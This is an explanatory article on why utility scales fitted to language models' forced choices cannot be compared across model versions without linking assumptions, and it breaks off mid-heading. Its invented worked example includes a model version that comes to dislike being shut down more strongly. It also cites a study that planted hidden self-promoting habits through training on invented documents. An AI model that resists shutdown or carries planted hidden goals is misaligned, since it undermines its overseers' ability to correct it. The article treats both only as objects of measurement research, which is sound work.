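# Comparing utility scales across language model versions: anchor outcomes and test equating

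## How a model's preferences become numbers

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude replace the language model behind the chatbot every few months, and each version may have different preferences about what is good and bad. Since 2025, researchers have measured these preferences with a method from psychology and economics. They make the model choose between pairs of outcomes, which are states of the world described in words, such as "a stranger's life is saved". From the choices they compute a number for each outcome, called its utility, which is higher the more readily the model picks that outcome over others.

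A model's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of its utility scale, and the computation for each version sets them separately. If a saved life has a utility of 3 in the old version and 6.5 in the new one, the difference doesn't establish that the new version has a stronger preference for saving lives. Similarly, thermometers showing 20 and 68 may be measuring the same temperature, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Subtracting utilities across versions requires first aligning the two scales, usually by finding some outcomes whose utility plausibly stayed the same.

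### From a forced choice to a percentage

Most of this work follows *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which uses 500 varied outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. The prompt presents two outcomes as Option A and Option B, asks which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and requires a one-letter reply. This is a forced choice because the prompt does not allow "neither" or "it depends". Here, "prefer" means only that the model picks one outcome more often than the other. The method does not require knowing whether anything like wanting lies behind the choice.

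One reply is weak evidence because a language model normally answers with some randomness. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software draws one. The researchers therefore asked the model each question ten times in each order of the options, 20 times in all, and recorded the share of replies that favoured each outcome. If the model picks the house over the kayak 16 times out of 20, the house's share is 80%.

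The order in which two outcomes are presented can affect a model's choice. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, always replied "A", whichever option was listed as A. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, it always chose the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference when the format requires a choice. Averaging the replies over both orders gives 50–50, which is consistent with that interpretation. With only one order, the same replies would have counted as a unanimous preference for whichever outcome came first. The researchers also found that, across many models, utilities computed from averaged replies predicted other choices much better than utilities computed without averaging.

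Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so collecting 20 replies for each would take about 2.5 million questions per model. In the final version of their paper, published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report using 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. They started with a random set in which each outcome appeared in two pairs, computed provisional utilities, and then added pairs in batches of 500. Each batch favoured outcomes that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons so far. Close pairs are more useful because, if a model gives the same answer all 20 times, its replies show which outcome it prefers but almost nothing about how strongly. The team ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 open-source and five proprietary.

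Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, wrote 144 teaching scenarios and presented all 10,296 pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, collecting five replies for each order of the two scenarios. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restricts the model to a single output token (a word or piece of a word) and uses the raw scores, called logits, that the model computes for the permitted answers. The difference between two logits determines the exact probability of each answer, so one pass through the model can replace repeated sampling.

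### From percentages to utilities

The percentages still have to be converted into a scale. According to decision theory, if an agent has a preference (or is indifferent) between every two outcomes, and its preferences never run in a circle, then some set of numbers ranks the outcomes correctly. These conditions determine only the order of the numbers, so utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of four outcomes as well as 0, 1, 50 and 1,000 do.

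To get distances, researchers use the model's inconsistency. If it chooses a house over a kayak 99 times in 100 but a car over a kayak only 60 times in 100, it seems reasonable to place the house further from the kayak than the car. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned this idea into a formula in 1927. In a Thurstonian model each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μx and spread σx. On each occasion the agent picks whichever outcome happens to be higher. The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so the chance that x wins is

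P(x beats y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Equal means give Φ(0), which is 50%. If both spreads are 1 and the means differ by 1, the chance is Φ(1/√2), about 76%. A difference of 2 gives 92%, and a difference of 3 gives 98%.

A computer then searches for the means and spreads whose predicted percentages come closest to the recorded ones. Each outcome has its own mean and spread, so 500 outcomes require 1,000 numbers. The term "a model's utilities" usually refers to the means.

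Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out of the fit. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the winner 92.0% of the time, against 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. Autenrieth got 92.79% for GPT-5.1. So a single scale summarises a model's choices well. But the test counts only whether the utilities predict the right winner, and any numbers in the same order would score just as well. It therefore supports the ranking much more directly than the distances between utilities, and comparing versions by subtraction depends on those distances.

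Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of Thurstone's model in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each outcome has a single utility u, and

P(x beats y) = e^ux / (e^ux + e^uy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ux − uy))

The Bradley–Terry model assumes noise that follows a logistic curve, which resembles the normal curve but has slightly heavier tails, and that is the same size for every outcome. The log odds of preferring one outcome to another equal the utility gap between them, which makes the model convenient for work with logits. The same preferences give different utility gaps under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference in the Bradley–Terry model and 76% in a Thurstonian model with spreads of 1, so if a language model splits a pair 76 to 24, the outcomes are 1 unit apart on the Thurstonian scale and about 1.15 units apart on the Bradley–Terry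 scale.

Economists use both formulas, often with an explicit parameter for noise. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) writes the logistic version with each utility divided by a number λ, and classes both it and the normal version as models in which choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) gives a general form, P = f((u(x) − u(y))/λ), where λ stands for how hard the choice is. In both papers' formulas, the percentages depend on the utility gap only through its ratio to the noise parameter λ.

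### Why choices leave the zero and the unit open

A few lines of algebra make the point exact for the Thurstonian model. Take any number b and any positive number a. Replace every mean μ by aμ + b and every spread σ by aσ. The top of the fraction becomes

(aμx + b) − (aμy + b) = a(μx − μy)

and b has gone. The bottom becomes

√(a²σx² + a²σy²) = a√(σx² + σy²)

The factor a now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and P(x beats y) is unchanged for every pair.

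The number b moves the zero of the scale, and a changes its unit. Every choice of a and b predicts the same percentages, so collecting more forced choices cannot determine either number. The researcher or the software has to set both by convention.

A common convention removes half of the freedom by setting every spread to 1. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) identifies the version with equal spreads as the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. The formula shrinks to

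P(x beats y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √2 )

Multiplying all the means by 2 would now change the percentages, because the spread is fixed. Adding the same number to every mean still doesn't change them, so the fit leaves only the zero point undetermined.

This looks like progress, and for a single version it is. Between versions, the difficulty with the unit has only moved out of sight. Suppose that the real utilities of a version, on some scale that does not change from release to release, are m, and that its answers carry noise of size s on that same scale. A fit that insists on spreads of 1 returns

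μ = m/s + b

with an arbitrary b. The unit of the fitted scale is the version's own noise. If a later version has exactly the same m but answers half as erratically, s halves and every distance between outcomes doubles. The Bradley–Terry model behaves the same way, since it too holds the size of the noise fixed.

The zero has to be placed separately for each fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities separately for each model and subject area, and nothing in the choices ties the zero of one fit to the zero of another. One simple rule is to set the average utility in each fit to zero. Without such a rule, the position of the zero depends on the program's starting values. Neither approach is a mistake, but neither gives any reason to think that zero means the same thing in different versions.

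The usual robustness checks provide no evidence about the zero and unit of a utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, varied the wording and option labels, and placed the questions in long software logs. They found high correlations between the resulting sets of utilities. But adding a constant to one set, or multiplying it by a positive factor, does not change the correlation. The high correlations are therefore good evidence only that the pattern of utilities is stable.

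### Two versions and five outcomes

An invented example shows how much trouble this can cause, because we know the true answer and can see exactly where a comparison goes wrong. The example has five outcomes: nothing changes (N), a school gets books (M), a house is saved from fire (K), a life is saved (L), and the model is shut down (S). Researchers fit a Thurstonian model to each of two model versions, with all spreads set to 1. The example leaves out sampling error, so the numbers are exact.

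| Outcome | Old version | New version | New minus old | True change, in old units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: nothing changes | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| M: a school gets books | 1 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| K: a house is saved from fire | 2 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| L: a life is saved | 3 | 6.5 | +3.5 | 0 |
| S: the model is shut down | −1 | −5.5 | −4.5 | −2 |

The new column comes from the old one in three steps. First, the utility of shutdown (S) fell from −1 to −3 while the others stayed the same, which gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and −3 for N, M, K, L and S. Second, the noise halved. The fit always sets the spread of the noise to 1, so all the distances double and the numbers become 0, 2, 4, 6 and −6. Third, the fit for the new version happened to put its zero half a unit lower, which adds 0.5 to every number and gives 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and −5.5.

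If we subtract the old values from the new ones, all five appear to have changed. The new version would seem to value a human life more than twice as highly, care more about houses and schoolbooks, and have developed a strong dislike of being shut down. Only the shutdown value really changed, and it changed by −2, not −4.5. The false gains are larger for better outcomes because stretching a scale always moves the points furthest from its middle the most. This pattern could be mistaken for a real shift in the model's preferences.

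Halving the noise is a plausible assumption. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that, across 20 models, more capable models have stronger and more transitive preferences, and newer versions are usually more capable. In the example, the old version picks the saved life over the saved house 76% of the time and the new version does so 92% of the time, although the gap in value between the life and the house is the same for both versions.

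The five outcomes in this example stand in for the longer list a real study would need. In the new version, N and S are six units apart, so the model would choose shutdown over no change about once in 90,000 questions. That gap is too large to measure with twenty replies. A real study would include outcomes between N and S and add up the smaller gaps, using pairs for which the model doesn't always choose the same outcome.

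### What "the values changed" could mean

The simplest kind of change is a change in ranking. If the old version ranks the house above the books and the new version ranks the books above the house, something other than the scale has changed, because shifting the zero or stretching the scale by a positive factor cannot reorder outcomes. In the example, both versions rank the outcomes in the same order (L, K, M, N, S).

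The order can stay the same while relative distances change. In the old version, the step from S up to N is as long as the step from N up to M. In the new version, it is three times as long. Ratios of distances do not depend on the zero or the unit, so the change is real. It also affects choices, at least for a model that ranks gambles by their average utility, a property that Mazeika and colleagues found to hold more closely in more capable models. If such a model must choose between "nothing changes" and a gamble between a saved life and its own shutdown, the old version is indifferent when the chance of saving the life is one in four, and the new version when it is one in two.

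If a uniform shift raised the new version's utility for every outcome, including "nothing changes", by two units, its choices between outcomes would stay the same. Someone who takes utility to be only a summary of choices would say that nothing has changed. Someone who thinks a model might hold values in a fuller sense could call the shift a change, but couldn't detect it with forced choices.

In the table, only S changed because the example was built that way, but the new version's replies do not show this. If S had stayed at −1 while the other four outcomes each rose by two units, and the noise had halved as before, the fit would return the same column, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and −5.5, because its zero point is arbitrary. The column would also be the same if the noise and N had not changed, M, K and L had doubled, and S had fallen from −1 to −6. The choices are therefore equally consistent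 with a stronger dislike of shutdown, a new enthusiasm for everything else, and a general strengthening of values with an especially steep fall for shutdown.

A model's utilities may also depend on what it already believes, because the prompts describe news about the world without saying what the world was like before. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model which already believes that cancer has been cured may give a low utility to the observation that it has been, and they conclude that utilities from different models are "not perfectly comparable". They report little distortion from this in practice. It is a greater concern when comparing versions of a model, because a newer version has usually learned from more recent text and may rate an outcome differently because its beliefs about the world have changed, even if its preferences have not.

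To choose among the three explanations, a researcher needs a reason from outside the new version's replies to believe that particular outcomes kept their utility or that the noise stayed the same.

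## Choice noise sets the unit of the scale

A fit with fixed noise gives each utility divided by the version's choice noise, so a version that answers more consistently appears to hold stronger values. In the running example, the old version values the saved life 2 units above the schoolbooks and picks the life 92% of the time. The new version values both outcomes as the old one does but has half the noise, so it picks the life 99.8% of the time and the fitted gap is 4.

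Doubling the gap in value without changing the noise would give the same 99.8%. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves the corresponding theorem for choices among gambles, where a parameter replaces the noise and measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in expected utility. It therefore matters how much the noise varies between versions, and why.

### Temperature and training

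Part of the noise in a language model's choices comes from the temperature, a number that the researcher sets. The software divides the model's logits by the temperature before drawing each word. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* interprets temperature as the size of the random part of a model's utilities. Suppose a model with two permitted answers gives the first one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the logit gap doubles and the share rises to 88%. The utility gap in a Bradley–Terry fit would also double, although the model is the same. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest logit, so its choices reveal only the ranking.

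Mazeika and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 1. When they refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at other temperatures, the mean utilities correlated above 0.99. But temperature should affect the unit of the scale, and a change of unit does not change a correlation.

Using one temperature for both versions removes only this source of difference, because further training can also enlarge or shrink the logit gaps. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* converts utility differences into logits with a scale factor κ, which it assumes is the same for every prompt. That seems reasonable within one model, but there is no comparable reason to expect the same κ in two versions that were trained differently.

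### The same problem with human choices

In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere explained this problem for the multinomial logit model, a standard tool in marketing research for analysing which products people pick. The model's coefficients depend on both a group's tastes and how randomly it chooses, so two groups of shoppers with identical tastes can appear to differ in how much they care about price.

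Some researchers have argued that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is purely a difference in scale. Some people choose more randomly than others, which makes all of their weights smaller. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) develops a model that allows for differences in both taste and scale, and compares it with simpler models on ten data sets. Other economists have warned that even such a model may fail to separate the two.

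In the best-known example, from sociology, Allison (1999), *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, used separate regressions to predict promotion to associate professor for 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article appeared to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, which suggests that men got more credit for the same work. But every coefficient was closer to zero for women, which would also happen if chance and unmeasured factors played a larger part in their careers. Allison had independent reason to think they did, because women's career patterns varied more in that period. When he let the noise differ by sex, he no longer found significant evidence that any of the effects differed (p = 0.13).

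Allison's data, like a language model's choices, couldn't separate different effects from different noise. He solved this by assuming that at least one effect was the same for both sexes. The ratio of its two coefficients then equals the ratio of the noise, and multiplying by that ratio puts all the other coefficients on a common scale. For two versions of a language model, the equivalent is to assume that the utility of an outcome, or the gap in utility between two outcomes, didn't change.

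Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, replied that most researchers need not worry. A logit coefficient also describes the observed outcome directly, as a change in the log odds of promotion, so in that sense it is comparable between groups. The problem arises only for researchers interested in an unobserved continuous quantity behind the yes-or-no outcome, who should try to measure it better. Kuha and Mills note that this quantity may be the real object of study in some fields, such as the economics of choice, where it is the difference between two utilities. The claim that a new version values human life more therefore falls within their exception, while the claim that it picks the saved life more often is about observed choices and needs no linking.

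### How much the noise differs between models

Mazeika and colleagues measured decisiveness, the average confidence with which a model picks one outcome of a pair. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were more decisive and had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the share was below 1% in the largest models. Less noise would produce both trends, but so would larger gaps in value.

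*AI Revealed Preferences* confirms the trend on newer models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in experiments where the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Preference strength, the average distance of the fitted win probabilities from 50%, rose with a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.51 when the models chose between questions to answer and 0.55 when they chose between work tasks. The evidence that more capable models have fewer cycles is weaker, because for the work tasks the link was no longer significant without the seven models that most strongly favoured one position on the page.

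The trend is not regular enough to predict the noise of a particular version. Arcadia Alignment's informal research note *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) found that decisiveness rises with capability within a model family, but the relationship is no longer steady among the most capable models of different families.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. They compared seven graded variants of each of 100 outcomes with 30 fixed outcomes. A coherent chooser should pick a better variant at least as often as a worse one. The full model passed this test in 41.3% of cases and the smaller Mini in 54.1%. When the models could reason in writing before answering, the figures rose to 58.6% and 74.3%. The test is strict because a single small dip among the seven variants counts as a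 failure. It is also lenient because an outcome that wins every trial at every grade passes automatically. Even so, the effect of reasoning is large. If researchers test the old version without reasoning and the new one with it, the unit will probably differ for that reason alone.

The sharpest changes in noise come from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents to plant a hidden habit, such as self-promotion. They measured decisiveness as the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of picking the first. It is 0% for a model that chooses at random and 100% for one that always makes the same choice from a given pair. This training cut the decisiveness of Llama-3.3-70B from 84.8% to 41.6%. The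 team then trained the habit into an earlier checkpoint, from before the model's training as an assistant, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. This planted the beliefs about as strongly, but decisiveness fell only to 73.3%. Two versions with nearly the same planted beliefs can therefore differ greatly in noise.

A rough conversion, which is not in the paper, shows how such a drop changes the unit. If a version's utilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the noise in each outcome's utility has a standard deviation of 1, the version's decisiveness is (2/π) × arctan(s). A decisiveness of 84.8% then corresponds to s = 4.1 and one of 41.6% to s = 0.77, so the typical gap between two outcomes shrinks to less than a fifth of its former size. Subtracting one version's fitted utilities from the other's would suggest that the model had become indifferent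 to nearly every outcome.

Nutter and colleagues treat the drop as damage to the model's consistency, separate from any change in what it prefers. Arcadia Alignment offers some support for this. It found that similar models also became worse at following instructions, and that one often failed to use its reasoning format correctly. A reader of the note objected that the loss of decisiveness may be real but the other signs of damage are weak. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models contradict themselves more than leading models when asked the same thing again. Training data with longer reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and changing the tone of the answers made no discernible difference.

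### When the noise is more than one number

Choice noise may not be a single quantity that stretches or shrinks the whole scale, as we have assumed so far. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven open-weight models chose repeatedly between jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Suppose a model has one ordering and the same kind of independent noise for every item. If it usually chooses x over y and y over z, it should then choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were fixed.

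A Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own spread can also break the rule, so the result doesn't exclude every single-scale fit. But no single-scale fit can produce a true cycle like the one in gpt-oss-20b, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues got better predictions from a model that mixes several orderings and allows the language model to choose at random in some share of its replies. Random replies alone are enough to keep the scale from having a single unit. Suppose a fifth of a version's replies are random and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit ignores this. The fit then estimates a true utility gap of 1 as 0.78 and a true gap of 4 as 2.05. If the next version stops choosing at random, its small measured gaps grow by about 30% and its large ones nearly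 double, so no single conversion factor can correct both.

### Twenty wins in twenty tries

Consistent answers also make distances harder to measure. Suppose a model picks the life over the books in all 20 replies. A model with a true rate of 86% would do this 5% of the time, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is at least 86% and the gap at least 1.5 units on the Thurstonian scale. But the replies put no upper limit on the gap, because a gap of 3 produces this result about 71% of the time and a gap of 6 almost always does. In the running example, the old version would pick the life in all 20 replies about one time in five, and the new version about 19 times in 20.

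Utilities are usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed replies most probable. If a version chooses the same outcome every time it is offered a pair, a larger gap always makes the replies more probable, so the best fit for that pair alone is infinite. Kuha and Mills note the same limit in logit models, where the estimated log odds ratio is defined only if neither proportion is 0 or 1. With many outcomes, other comparisons can keep the gap finite. A finite Bradley–Terry fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every outcome to every other, including from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A perfectly consistent version never chooses a lower-ranked outcome over a higher-ranked one, so its replies don't determine any of the distances.

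Researchers therefore use regularisation to keep the numbers finite. *AI Revealed Preferences* penalises large utilities, and in one analysis it also adds imaginary wins and losses so that the fit doesn't diverge when one option always wins. Chawla and colleagues assume in advance that the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero. The table below shows how much such decisions can matter. It uses the simplest method, which adds the same number of imaginary wins to each side before computing the gap.

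| Imaginary wins added to each side | Fitted gap after 20 wins in 20 | Fitted gap after 100 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | infinite |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

All these numbers are for a model that gave the same answer every time. Asking 100 times instead of 20 raises the fitted gap by 0.7 to 0.9 units, so two studies of the same version could differ by that much because one asked more times than the other.

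This smoothing hides more of the increase in a gap for distant pairs than for close ones. In the running example, with 20 replies per pair and half an imaginary win added to each side, the true gap between the house and the books doubles from 1 to 2 in units of each version's noise, and the fitted gap goes from about 0.9 to 1.8. The true gap between the life and the books doubles from 2 to 4, but the fitted gap only goes from about 1.8 to 2.8.

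The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center collects one reply for each order of a pair, fits a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, and converts the results into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Its description of the method includes no penalty for extreme scores. A 400-point difference always means odds of 10 to 1 in each model's own choices. If a company has 1,900 points with one model and 1,700 with another, the first model may favor the company more strongly, or it may just choose more consistently.

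### Measuring the gaps with closer pairs

The best remedy for saturation is to add up smaller gaps between closer outcomes, as the example already required for shutdown and "nothing changes". By a standard measure of statistical information, one reply about an evenly matched pair gives as much information about a gap as 28 replies about the life and the books in the new version. Each step adds its own sampling error, and the sum is right only if the outcomes lie on a single scale, an assumption that Chawla and colleagues dispute. Comparing the distant pair directly is a useful check where the model still sometimes picks the less preferred outcome.

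Collecting more replies helps slowly. If all 20 replies agree, that shows the gap is above 1.5. With 100 replies the bound rises to 2.7, and with 1,000 to 3.9. Reading the probabilities from the logits avoids the problem, because even a tiny chance of the other answer shows up. But developers don't always release logits, and if a model reasons before it answers, the logits depend on the reasoning it happened to produce, so repeated sampling is necessary again.

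The comparisons also have to connect the whole list of outcomes. If the model never compares AI rights with household goods, or always picks the same group when it does, the distance between the two groups comes from the regularisation. A researcher should then add outcomes that fall between the groups, or avoid reporting that distance.

The adaptive method of Mazeika and colleagues helps by favouring close pairs, but it chooses them from each model's provisional utilities. Two versions will therefore answer different questions, and the regularisation may affect them differently. An optional last step fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions and then fits again. Counting these predictions as outright wins will push distant outcomes further apart without new evidence. A fairer comparison would give both versions a shared set of pairs, add close pairs for each, and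 use the same temperature, number of replies and regularisation. Researchers should report these settings and repeat the fit with a weaker and a stronger penalty. A supposed change in values that appears with only one of the penalties is not evidence about the model.

### When less noise is itself the change

The remedies remove noise before comparing values, which for some purposes discards the most important result. In the running example, the old version picks the books over the life about once in 13 replies, and the new version does so about once in 430. That improvement matters to someone who relies on single replies from the model. Once a researcher divides out the noise, both versions have the same gap of 2, and the comparison no longer shows the improvement.

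Researchers don't agree on what decisiveness is. *AI Revealed Preferences* calls it the strength of a preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a model is developing preferences over more pairs of outcomes, and Nutter and colleagues treat it as a kind of consistency that training can damage. Nutter and colleagues use the same formula as *AI Revealed Preferences*, apart from a factor of two. A rise in decisiveness would be a change in the model's values if the formula measures strength, or in its choice noise if it measures consistency, and the choices fit both descriptions equally well.

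A reasonable compromise is to report decisiveness separately, alongside the linked utilities. If the cause of a change in decisiveness is known, it can settle whether the change counts as a change of values. A lower temperature, for example, does not. A change in training is harder to classify, especially if the model's inconsistency comes from following several preference orderings. Suppose the old version follows one ordering in 80% of its replies and a conflicting one in the other 20%, and training removes the second. Fitting a single scale would mostly show a drop in noise, although the model has lost a whole set of preferences. Finding that change requires looking for separate orderings in the old version's replies before dividing out the noise.

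## Standardising each version on its own outcomes

Standardising puts two versions on comparable scales using only each version's own utilities. For each version, the researcher subtracts the average utility from every outcome's utility and divides the result by the standard deviation of the utilities. The resulting z-scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each version, so an outcome at 1.5 lies one and a half standard deviations above that version's average.

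Standardising works exactly if only the noise changed between versions. Subtracting the average removes the arbitrary zero, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the noise, because the standard deviation scales with the fitted distances. Problems arise when some of the values have changed as well.

Some software standardises automatically. *Extracting utility functions from LLMs*, a blog post that re-implements the method of Mazeika and colleagues, standardises the means inside the fit. Its code divides the noise variances by the square of the means' standard deviation, so the predicted percentages stay the same. A uniform drop in noise then shrinks the fitted spreads σ but does not change the means. Q Research Software, a program for analysing consumers' choices, offers utilities with a mean of 0, or with a mean of 0 and a maximum range of 100.

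For their robustness checks, Mazeika and colleagues write that they "aligned the mean utility values" of different runs before correlating them. They don't say whether or how they rescaled the utilities for their comparison between models, so anyone who wants to reproduce it has to guess. They probably standardised, since they built a random baseline from numbers between −3 and 3 to match the scale of their real results, and 500 utilities with a standard deviation of 1 would typically span about that range.

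### Five outcomes under four rules

In the running example, the old version's utilities have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, and the new version's have a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 4.12. Standardising therefore moves "Nothing changes" (N) from (0 − 1)/1.41 = −0.71 to (0.5 − 1.7)/4.12 = −0.29, an apparent rise of 0.42. The table gives the apparent change in each outcome under this rule and three others. Only the utility of shutdown (S) truly changed, and the last column gives that change in each rule's unit.

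| Rule | N | M | K | L | S | True change in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | +0.42 | +0.19 | −0.03 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −1.41 |
| Set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 | +0.25 | +0.17 | +0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the mean distance from it | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.83 | −1.67 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the median distance from it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

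With z-scores, N moves more than any other outcome, although its utility never changed. S moves less than N, and by less than a quarter of the correct amount. Someone reading the first row would conclude that the new version values the status quo more than the old one did and values saving lives slightly less.

The 0–1 rule, also called the range rule, does worse in one respect because it hides any fall in S. S is the worst outcome in both versions, so the rule sets it to 0 both times. The whole change appears instead in the scaled values of the outcomes between the worst and the best.

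The last rule gets every number right. The median outcome is M in both versions, and the median distance from M is 1 in the old version and 2 in the new one. These values don't depend on how far S fell, so the rule recovers the correct zero and unit. Subtracting the median alone would not correct the unit, so L would seem to gain 2 and S to lose 6.

But the median rule assumes that most outcomes kept their utility. The replies are equally consistent with S staying at −1 while the other four outcomes each rose by two units. In that case, the median rule would still show a fall in S and no change elsewhere, which is wrong for all five outcomes. The assumption about the model is often sensible, but the arithmetic can't confirm it.

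### Why the unchanged outcome moves

In the old version's units, only S changes, falling from −1 to −3. This lowers the mean from 1 to 0.6 and raises the standard deviation from 1.41 to 2.06. N was 1 unit below the mean and is now 0.6 below it, and dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks that distance further. S was 2 units below the mean and is now 3.6 below it, but dividing by the larger standard deviation removes most of that increase.

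Standardising even limits how far S can appear to fall. With n outcomes, a z-score can be at most √(n − 1) from zero, which is 2 for five outcomes. If the new version's utility for shutdown fell without limit, the z-score of S would approach −2, an apparent fall of 0.59. The other four z-scores would all approach +0.5, so N would appear to rise by 1.21, about twice as much.

With 500 outcomes, a change in one makes little difference to the mean and spread, but a change in a group of related outcomes does. Suppose 50 outcomes concern the treatment of AI systems, and these 50 are as varied as the rest and have the same average. Further training lowers each by two standard deviations. The mean falls by 0.2 and the standard deviation grows by 17%. After standardising, a typical one of the 50 seems to have fallen by about 1.5 instead of 2, and almost all of the 450 unchanged outcomes seem to have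 moved. An unchanged outcome near the bottom of the list, at −2, appears to gain almost half a standard deviation, and one near the top, at +2, appears to lose a tenth of one.

For the same reason, the results depend on which outcomes the researcher included. If the researcher leaves S off the list in the running example, the other four outcomes have identical z-scores in both versions, so the apparent changes in N, M, K and L all came from S. If the researcher instead lists S twice, in slightly different words but with the same utility, the apparent fall in S shrinks from 0.33 to 0.18 and the apparent rise in N grows to 0.45. A change in the model's utilities on one subject therefore looks smaller when more of the list covers that subject.

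Adding duplicate outcomes doesn't affect the 0–1 rule, but adding a new extreme does. If the researcher adds a terrible outcome with a utility of −9 in old units, and this utility is the same in both versions, the 0–1 rule becomes correct. S then falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and no other outcome's value changes. The rule works when the best and worst outcomes on the list didn't change between versions.

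### Do models converge on the same values?

One of the best-known claims about the values of language models rests on standardised comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. They called this utility convergence. They measured the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models and found that it rose with the models' scores on the MMLU knowledge test, across different model families.

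Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of utilities, treating each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per outcome. It multiplies the two utilities of each outcome, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows. A value of 1 means that the arrows point the same way. Multiplying a whole list by a positive number doesn't change the angle, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the result, but the choice of zero does. In the running example, the cosine similarity of the two versions is 0.95. Adding 10 to every utility in the new version changes none of its choices but lowers the similarity to 0.81. If the researcher first subtracts each list's mean, the cosine becomes the ordinary correlation coefficient, here 0.96, and the zero no longer matters. The paper calls its similarities correlations, which suggests that the team subtracted the means.

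The second piece of evidence is that models' utilities differ less from each other as MMLU scores rise. For each model, Mazeika and colleagues took the four models closest to it in MMLU score, computed the standard deviation of the models' utilities for each outcome, and averaged over the outcomes. In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS, they report a correlation of −0.976 between this average and MMLU score.

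That looks like strong independent support, but a little algebra shows that the two measures carry nearly the same information. Take two standardised lists, z and w, and average the squared difference over all outcomes:

mean of (z − w)² = mean of z² + mean of w² − 2 × mean of zw = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

Here r is the correlation between the lists, so the average squared change depends only on r. In the running example r is 0.96 and the mean squared change is 0.077, matching the first row of the table. For a group of models, the variance of an outcome's utilities is half the average squared difference between pairs of models. Averaged over outcomes, that variance is 1 − r, where r is now the average correlation within the group. If the team standardised the utilities, a group with an average correlation of 0.5 has a spread of roughly 0.7, and one with 0.99 has a spread of roughly 0.1. Mazeika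 and colleagues describe the spread as "another visualization" of the same phenomenon.

The team suggests that the models converge because their pre-training data, the text they learn from before being trained as assistants, largely overlap. That may be right, but correlations can also rise for a less interesting reason.

### How falling noise can look like agreement

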